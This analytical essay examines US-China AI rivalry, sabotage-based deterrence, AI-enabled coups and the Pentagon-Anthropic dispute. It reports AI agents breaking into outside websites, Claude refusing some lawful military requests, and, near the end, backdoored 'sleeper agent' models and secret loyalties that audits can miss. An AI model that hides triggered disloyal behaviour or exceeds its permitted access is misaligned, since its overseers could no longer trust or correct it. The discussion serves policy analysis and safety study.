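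The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. A fall from 50 to 21 percent would cause a war if it happened in a single period, but not if it happened over four, through 44, 37 and 29 percent, because the rising state could make up for each smaller fall with a better offer.

Making war more damaging to both sides hardly helps at first. If each side loses 3 by fighting, the threshold falls only from 43 to 41 percent, because the weakening state can also expect worse offers later. Once the loss exceeds 4, however, the weakening state does better to hold the prize for one period and lose everything afterwards than to fight.

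These results assume that the shift is permanent and that the leader later offers the weaker state only as much as it would expect from war. A more generous leader would give its rival less reason to fight. The weaker state would also wait if the lead were small and temporary, with p falling to 30 percent for one period and then returning to 50. But if p fell to 20 percent for one period, the leader would do better to attack before its advantage disappeared, since war would be worth 7 to it and peace at most 6.4. The weaker state would foresee this and fight first.

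Real governments do not know these odds, and they often hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Before 1914, by contrast, German leaders feared Russia would soon be too strong to beat, and some historians think this made them more willing to risk war.

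### When an AI lead would provoke an attack

China has little reason to attack over its present lag of about seven months, because it may well catch up. The danger would be greatest if a government believed it was about to fall behind for good. An intelligence explosion could create that belief by squeezing many years of change into a period too short for governments to negotiate new bargains, like the one-step fall in the example.

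Nuclear weapons should deter both sides from full-scale war, because each would lose far more than it could win. They do much less to deter a covert attack on a computer network. A rival that feared falling behind in AI would therefore probably begin with sabotage, although sabotage could grow into a war that neither side had planned.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases a theory of deterrence on this kind of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project. Each state expects this, so none of them makes such a bid.

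Rivals would have two reasons to act. The leader might control a superintelligence and use it against them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, and they set out a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making processors fail more often.
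3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

They expect the lower steps to be enough. Training runs have unpredictable results even when nothing is wrong, so a developer might not notice interference. Protecting a project from the higher steps would be very hard, because no current defence can protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

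The theory also requires each side to remain vulnerable. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings that states will not fortify their data centres. They also propose building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

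A state that relies on MAIM threatens to attack an AI project its rival is still building, so it has to judge what the project will become. A nuclear power doesn't have to make that judgment, because it threatens to retaliate after an attack, which everyone would notice. This makes MAIM closer to preventive war in Powell's theory than the Cold War comparison suggests.

### Objections to MAIM

In their 2025 critique *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy question whether rivals can hold back each other's AI development through sabotage. One difficulty is telling how far a rival has got, since satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it.

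Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can easily spy on a rival's AI project. At most AI companies, they write, a spy would need only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service. They also propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The espionage argument is a good one while security is poor, but a state far ahead in AI might use its systems to find such flaws first and shut spies out. Its rivals would then lose sight of the project just when the gap was widening fastest.

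The red lines are also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. But companies can automate research a little at a time, and no single step has to look like a bid for world domination. They reply that governments should discuss the escalation ladder in advance and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Deterrence can work despite some vagueness, as American policy on Taiwan has for decades, but a vague line raises the risk that a government will attack over something harmless.

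A developer could also spread its computing across many sites or countries to make sabotage harder. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI computing power is in large data centres, and that a state unable to reach the project itself could threaten other targets. But computing may not stay so concentrated, and threatening other targets would turn sabotage into a wider conflict.

Even successful sabotage may delay a project only briefly if it comes late. Suppose an attack destroys 80 percent of a project's computing power, and the remaining work takes five times as long. A project with a year of work left would finish four years late, but a project with a month left would finish only four months late. A rival therefore has good reason to attack early, when it is least certain that the project is dangerous.

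Past sabotage has mostly delayed programmes without ending them. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues use as a comparison, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger nuclear programme in secret. A delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

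Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as an account of what a frightened government might do than as a reason to expect stability. The threat of sabotage could deter an open, centralised project, but it gives a determined state an incentive to hide and disperse its work, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a close race is dangerous and that a healthy lead would give the United States a margin for safety. If its researchers were not sure they could control the next generation of AI systems, they could use some of the lead to solve the problem. With a two-year lead, the country could stop for six months, which it would be afraid to do if it were only two months ahead.

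*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of teams racing to build AI, in which a team can finish sooner by neglecting safety. The danger is lower when differences in skill matter more than willingness to take risks, because the best team can be careful and still win. But teams that know more about one another's progress may take greater risks, because each can see how careful it can be without losing. Inspections meant to calm a rivalry could therefore make a close race more dangerous.

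A leading country cannot use the same months of its lead both to pause and to keep a decisive advantage, as Aschenbrenner proposes. If it is seven months ahead and pauses for six, it has one month left, which is hardly a decisive advantage. A pause also protects the world only if the follower learns to control its own systems or the leader uses its remaining advantage to stop the follower from building dangerous ones.

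A larger lead might not make the leader feel safe enough to pause. Qian observes that commentators keep describing China as catching up, whatever the tests show, which suggests that American leaders might doubt their lead even if it grew. The growing gap would also give China a stronger reason to interfere. The argument for a safety margin works best if the rival either cannot see the lead or does not expect the leader to use it as a weapon.

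### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions on which the case for racing depends: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. If both are true, China will also understand the implications of an American superintelligence project and treat it as a threat to its survival.

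The United States would then avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might fail to see the importance of superintelligence, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its size. Or China might believe it could still win the race, in which case an American victory is far from certain. Katzke and Futerman think a desperate rival might try a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited.

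Their second danger is loss of control. An AI system that could defeat another superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. Theory suggests that control would be hardest when progress is very rapid, as a decisive advantage requires, and competition would leave less time for testing. Their third danger is that the project would undermine democracy in the winning country.

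They conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The table illustrates the difference with invented scores for one government, where higher is better.

| One government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 2 |

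In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it prefers to hold back as long as its rival does the same. With these scores, a government in a trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so.

That threshold rises steeply if being the only one to hold back would be a disaster. Changing the score for that outcome from 1 to −8 raises the necessary confidence from 50 to 91 percent. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a way to verify that nobody cheats. They think verification could work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. That claim is doubtful, since the same companies now use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to do research.

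The argument is strong against people who hold both of its assumptions, as Aschenbrenner largely does. It is weaker against a government that is confident it can control its AI and does not expect its rival to attack, because that government would still prefer to race alone. Katzke and Futerman also say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. However, the Chinese government might see little difference between the two policies.

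### How a leader could reassure its rival

The commitment problem makes it hard to calm the fear of "trampling" that *Demonstrating Restraint* describes. To be useful, a reassurance has to constrain the leader after the leader has become stronger, when it has the most to gain from breaking its word.

Some forms of restraint take longer to reverse than others. A leading state could promise not to aim its cyberweapons at its rival's nuclear command systems, but it could break that promise within hours, perhaps without anyone noticing. If it chose not to build the satellites and interceptors that a disarming attack would need, reversing that decision would take years and be visible from space, which would give the rival time to respond. The leading state could also reduce the shift in power itself by sharing access to its best models, as long as the rival could keep running them after a quarrel.

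Hardware could make other promises harder to break. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues (2025), proposes putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing. The second processor would monitor the chip's work and enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. Yonadav Shavit suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips could save occasional snapshots of the model they were training. Inspectors could later compare these with the developer's account of the training run.

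Such guarantees are years away from covering a whole country. Millions of existing chips lack the necessary hardware, and each government would suspect the other's chips of hiding a back door. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over this concern about its H20 chip. A casing that stops today's engineers from tampering with a chip might also fail against a state with superintelligence, which is when the guarantee matters most.

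Inspections are risky too, because an inspector who learns enough to confirm that a project is safe may also learn how to copy or sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector that examines the code on site and reports only whether the developer is following the rules. They describe the idea as speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and the developer would have to show it every relevant computer.

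### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved towards reassurance. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman criticise, he wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

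Anthropic committed only to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators inside American companies could catch dangerous behaviour early, but they would reassure Beijing only if it believed their reports.

If only American companies agreed to slow down, they could quickly use up their lead over China. If they worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to one month. The American government is therefore unlikely to support a long slowdown unless China joins it.

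President Trump has rejected binding international rules on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for all AI). He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that people had to watch.

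### The US–China dialogue

At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments nevertheless announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, except that the American one refers to superintelligence and the Chinese one to AI.

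According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of US-China talks on AI. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The next round was scheduled for 27 November, according to the report.

The incident channel addresses the risk that a government will mistake an AI agent's break-in for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's autonomous agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal, and Beijing might make that mistake if an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how either government would convince the other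 that a break-in was not deliberate.

Setting up a telephone line between the United States and China for AI incidents is easier than making it useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In mid-November it was still unclear what would count as an "incident" or who would answer the calls. Even a working channel can go unused, as when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

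The most ambitious result so far concerns military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI appeared in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that China's account said AI should stay under human control but did not mention any limits on weapons. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. A single approval might satisfy the rule even if AI systems then chose thousands of targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed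 to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

These measures could make an accidental conflict less likely, but they do almost nothing about the commitment problem, because none of them limits what the leading state could do with its lead. American policy has continued to widen that lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

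Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of September may be about as much as the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes Beijing reluctant to accept limits that would keep it behind, but also gives it less reason to attack. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

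## Who controls the lead inside the leading country

The United States leads China in AI models, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build the best ones, not the American government. According to Segal, Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, about 3 percent of American private investment in AI in 2024. The power from an American lead could therefore go to the companies, the government, or a few people inside either, and other countries would have reason to care which.

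### The East India Company and Parliament

The East India Company is the best-known example of a private firm with the powers of a state. By 1765 it had an army, had conquered Bengal, and was collecting taxes from tens of millions of people there. The British government had very little say in how it ruled them.

The Company had been buying influence in London long before that. In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that the Company had paid large bribes to politicians. The House of Commons sent the Company's former governor, Thomas Cooke, to the Tower of London and impeached one of the king's chief ministers, the Duke of Leeds. After the conquest of Bengal, Company men came home with fortunes and bought seats in Parliament, and many other members owned Company stock. The Treasury also profited, because the Company agreed in 1767 to pay it £400,000 a year to keep Bengal's revenue.

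East India Company employees in Bengal traded without paying the duties their Indian competitors paid, and forced weavers to sell to them at low prices. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million. The Company kept collecting taxes, and Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that net revenue in 1771 was higher than before the famine.

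Parliament stepped in mainly because the Company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a loan.

| Year | What Parliament did | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent it £1.4 million, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India | Its army, its trade and the daily work of government |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control that could direct its civil and military policy | Its trade and most appointments |
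| 1813 and 1833 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, then all its trade | The administration of India, under the Board |
| 1858 | Gave its territory and army to the Crown after the Indian Rebellion | Almost nothing, and it closed in 1874 |

The East India Company won the right to tax Bengal in 1765. Ministers gained real authority over it 19 years later, in 1784, and the Crown took over completely in 1858. The Company's friends helped delay this. In 1783 Charles James Fox's government proposed a stronger law than the one passed in 1784. The Company campaigned against the bill, King George III let it be known that he would treat anyone who supported it in the House of Lords as an enemy, and both the bill and the government fell.

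State control also did little for the people the Company ruled or threatened. The Act of 1784 called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", but the Company, now under the Board's direction, went on to conquer most of the rest of the subcontinent. Moving power from a firm to a government changed who held it in Britain but gave Indians no vote.

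American AI companies are much easier for their government to control than the East India Company was for Britain's. They have no armies, and most of their data centres are in the United States, whereas a letter from London could take six months to reach Calcutta. But AI companies could gain power faster and less visibly than the East India Company did. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that a company might keep its best systems for its own research, so that only a few hundred or a few thousand people would know what those systems could do.

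### Why rulers need other people

A president or general cannot seize a country alone, because soldiers and officials have to carry out the orders. If enough of them refuse, the coup will fail. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, at least one commander did not pass on an order to drag lawmakers out, and within three hours the assembly voted to end martial law.

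Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each of whom would obey with a probability of 95 percent. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰

or about 0.6 percent. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance rises to 60 percent. Real refusals are not independent, because people watch what others do, and a coup can survive some of them. But the calculation shows how quickly the protection disappears as the number of necessary people falls.

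Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. They are writing about systems better than the top human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They describe three ways such systems could help a small group:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
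- Someone inside an AI project could train a secret loyalty into a model. If that model then helped to build military systems, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few senior people could have the best systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to take over.

The argument depends on how far AI has replaced people. A government that automates its paperwork still needs police officers who will arrest the opposition, and armed forces have been slow to adopt AI. A head of state who controlled only software would face a large human army. The danger would grow as robots took over the work of police and soldiers, although plotters with an exclusive lead in hacking might not need to wait for the robots.

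Replacing people with AI does not have to make a coup easier. Developers could train military systems to refuse clearly illegal orders. These systems might then be a better check than human officers, who can be swayed by threats to their families or offers of promotion. Whether they are depends on who trains them, who can retrain them and whether anyone else can find out what they were trained to do.

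### Permanent dictatorship

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives the risk of a permanent dictatorship as a main reason why the United States has to beat China. Past dictators needed people who might turn on them, and they eventually died or lost power. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot soldiers and police, constant surveillance and near-perfect lie detection to crush dissent for good. He trusts American institutions more than China's. He expects the US government to take charge of superintelligence through one large project, and he would rather have it under a military chain of command and the constitution than under the head of a private company.

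A robot police force that makes Chinese rule permanent would do the same for an American president who controlled it. Katzke and Futerman count damage to the winner's democracy among the dangers of an AI race. Davidson told Gultasli that it would be very dangerous for China to develop superintelligence while democracies lagged behind, but he also fears that companies or elected governments would use the technology to undermine democracy.

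The United States starts with courts, elections and a free press that China doesn't have, so an American victory is probably less likely to end in dictatorship. That does not settle whether a single government project is a good idea, because the project would both improve the odds of winning and put the technology in fewer hands. Suppose that without the project the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning and, if it wins, a 5 percent chance of a dictatorship at home. Assume also that a Chinese victory always means dictatorship. The total risk is

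0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05

or 33.5 percent. If the project raises the chance of winning to 80 percent but the chance of a dictatorship at home to 20 percent, the total becomes 36 percent. These numbers are invented, and others would favour the project. They show that ten extra points of winning can be worth less than the safeguards a country gives up for them.

### What a seizure of power would mean abroad

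Who controls the lead at home also affects how much power the leading country gains over others. Forethought's argument that one country could outgrow the rest depends on that country keeping others from copying its technology. In a democracy, companies and voters would probably resist efforts to do this.

A small group that had seized the state would face fewer obstacles. Davidson thinks it might want to dominate other countries for the same reason it wanted to dominate its own. If obedient AI systems ran the government and much of the economy, the group could also block the trades that would spread the technology. It could accept slower growth for a few years in return for a larger share of the world economy.

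Secrecy makes the two dangers more likely to occur together. If only a few people understood the leading country's latest methods, rivals would have more trouble stealing them, but outsiders would also have more trouble noticing that someone was preparing a coup. A coup could still destroy the lead, since engineers might flee or sabotage the project and other states might attack. Even so, allies who count on American restraint have good reason to worry about American institutions as well as American technology.

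### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how unsettled control of AI is in the United States. In negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic cut its restrictions from 25 pages to two, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Hindustan Times. It still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes the Pentagon as unwilling to let private suppliers dictate how it used technology it had bought.

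After talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. He also told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The government later conceded that no law allowed that ban, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*.

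The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, and courts reached opposite results on them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one based on a law against sabotage, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The ruling left the government free to choose another supplier. Lin had written in March that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported.

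On 25 September, a US appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the act covers anyone able to deny or disrupt the use of a technology, whatever their intentions. Two of the three judges accepted that software that might refuse a lawful task during an operation was a security risk. The Pentagon had some evidence for this worry, since Claude had refused requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

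Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, warning that no developer could promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,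 2026).

Outside the courts, the government has needed Anthropic's products even while punishing the company. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, but about a month later it said they did not have to do so at once. The National Security Agency kept testing Mythos, and a former official compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament".

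But the Pentagon was also finding substitutes. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's systems, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, still called the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, a figure Michael didn't dispute. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

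A company's refusal therefore limits the government only while its model is much better than the alternatives, since a single capable rival with fewer scruples could supply the government instead. So far, rivals have kept some limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This suggests that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was at least partly about who sets the limits, though the exact wording of the contracts may differ in ways that matter.

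The Pentagon has a point about accountability, since nobody elected Dario Amodei and a company able to veto surveillance could also veto something the country needs for its defence. I think Anthropic's two limits were defensible because they were narrow and public, but they are a poor substitute for a law, since the company could drop them and the government could buy from another company.

### The White House accord

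On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on how to control the companies' models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it again, and an independent committee of the board will receive both sets of reports.

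The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal way to enforce its terms, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

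The accord mainly addresses AI systems that do things their developers did not intend, which was a reasonable priority after a summer of break-ins by AI agents. It does much less about people who misuse systems that work as intended. A model that helped a chief executive or a president break the law might pass every check for hacking. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, who may not want to risk losing a client.

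Stronger rules may follow. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that has until about the start of February to recommend policies. He has said the force is considering requiring reports of AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management and independent evaluation, and California has passed laws on approving AI auditors. But the force's leaders include Michael, one of Anthropic's opponents in the Pentagon dispute. A body like this will probably watch the companies more closely than it watches the president.

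### The Communist Party and Chinese companies

The Chinese government has gone further in settling whether firms or the state come first. Companies must allow Communist Party branches, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Developers must register public chatbots with the internet regulator. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. Segal adds that China has spent a decade building a system to move civilian technology such as AI into the armed forces faster.

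Chinese companies have seen what happens to those who resist the government. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares worth more than $30 billion, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A Chinese AI company that refused the army as Anthropic refused the Pentagon could not count on a judge to side with it.

Party control in China makes a takeover by a company unlikely, but it does nothing to stop one leader from concentrating power. Xi Jinping still has to rely on people who might disobey him. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below Xi in the military command. AI that replaced officers like these would solve the problem of officers' loyalty, which has troubled Chinese leaders for as long as the party has had an army.

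### How well the safeguards would work

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups of people. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Rules against misuse would be the most direct protection if models followed them, but they conflict with what the Pentagon wants. An AI system that refuses illegal orders must decide which orders are illegal, and it will sometimes refuse a legal one. Under the appeals court's reasoning, uncertainty about when it will refuse can be grounds for excluding the supplier. Plotters also tend to present their orders as legal, as Yoon did with his decree. Congress could help by defining a few things that no government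 AI system may do for anyone, so that neither a company nor the Pentagon would have to decide in a crisis.

Audits can miss a secret loyalty planted in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Someone planting a secret loyalty could choose a much rarer trigger. If only one prompt in a million triggers the disloyal behaviour, an auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Auditors would do better if they could also inspect the training data, the records of who changed the model, and its internal workings.

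Having several suppliers helps only if their systems check one another. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 5 percent chance of hiding a secret loyalty, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 14 percent, so a country in which any one of the three systems could seize control would be worse off than with a single supplier. If all three had to agree to every important action, the chance that all were compromised would be one in 8,000. In practice the risks would not be independent, because developers copy one another's methods and the same government can put pressure on all of them.

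Sharing the best systems more widely would make it harder for a few people to use them in secret. Courts, legislators and opposition parties could also use them to find out what the executive was doing. But every extra group with access gives spies another target, so this safeguard may shorten the lead over China. American policy has so far given the executive branch early access. A June order lets it use a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners can, down from 90 in a draft, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some such period is necessary for testing, and a month's head start is small at today's pace of progress, though it would matter much more in an intelligence explosion.

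These measures won't help much if they come too late. Davidson's personal guess is that there is around a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. He thinks technology and political crises might then move about ten times as fast as before. At that speed, the 19 years between the Company gaining the right to tax Bengal and the creation of the Board of Control would shrink to less than two. Congress could pass rules on audits, access and illegal orders now, while the companies still need human staff and the government still needs human soldiers.
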